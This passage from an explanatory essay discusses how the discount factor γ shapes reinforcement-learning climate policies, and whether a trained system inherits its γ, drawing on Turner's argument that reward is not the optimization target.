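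If the yearly discount factor were 0.99, keeping warming to 2°C instead of 4°C in 2300 would add only about 0.014 to the return, even though it would raise that year's temperature reward from 0.25 to 0.50. Biswas and colleagues compare their finished policies by total output and average temperature over the whole period, which counts every year equally. But training with a low γ could miss a policy whose benefits come mostly after 2200, and that policy would then never be compared. The researchers make no policy recommendations, but they offer JUSTICE as a tool for climate negotiations, where all three conditions could hold.

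The length of a step matters here too. With five-year steps, a discount factor of 0.99 implies a pure rate of 0.2% a year, close to Stern's. With yearly steps, it implies 1% a year, close to the economists' average.

Researchers who use conventional climate models vary the discount rate and report the values they use. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) takes the economists' mean recommendation as its benchmark and repeats the analysis with the philosophers' mean and two other published rates. *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy with Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting* (2022) starts from a set of rates that might be appropriate. A minimax-regret policy is the one with the smallest worst-case shortfall, where the shortfall at each rate is measured against the best policy for that rate. Researchers could do the same with learned policies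 by training at several discount factors and scoring every policy at every rate.

### Does a trained system inherit its γ?

The designer chooses γ, and training a system with γ = 0.99 may not make the system itself care less about the future. In the essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it and doesn't automatically become what the system wants. For example, a robot that earns reward for putting rubbish in a bin may end up disposed to put rubbish in bins, with no concern for reward as such.

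The essay's argument about reward also applies to discounting. In a policy-gradient method, γ affects how much credit an action gets for what happens later. After training, the developer can delete γ without changing the policy's behavior. If the robot has come to want clean rooms, it need not want them 1% less for each step of delay. Similarly, training a language model at γ = 1 doesn't make it adopt Ramsey's view of saving. Its training treated all the tokens of an answer alike and didn't involve choices such as one between a holiday now and a pension later.

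A sceptical commenter on the essay agrees that learned policies probably aren't purely optimising anything, but argues that deep reinforcement learning typically uses gradient descent to find policies that achieve a lot of reward. If it succeeds, the resulting policy will make the trade-offs that the discounted sum favours. Some theorems guarantee that, under certain conditions, an algorithm will reach the best policy for its reward function. Turner answers that these conditions don't hold in the real world, since an agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself. He adds that selecting for reward also selects for anything that goes along with it, just as evolution selected for reproductive success and produced people who care about other things.

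The evidence on γ fits parts of both views. In *ProCredit*, agents trained with discounting learned to take fewer turns, so γ affected their behavior in tasks like those they trained on. But an agent can have a habit of finishing quickly without being indifferent to the distant future, and results from those tasks can't show whether the agents were indifferent.

Turner's argument is mainly about policy-gradient methods. A Q-learning agent, however, picks the action with the highest discounted value every time it acts, so γ is built into its decisions.

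To test whether a trained system has a time preference of its own, researchers would have to offer it choices over delays longer than its training episodes, and vary the number of steps while keeping the clock time fixed. If its trade-offs changed with the number of steps, that would suggest they came from γ. Researchers would also need an independent estimate of what the system values because, as Pitis showed, any discount factor can explain the best behaviour if the rewards can be chosen freely.
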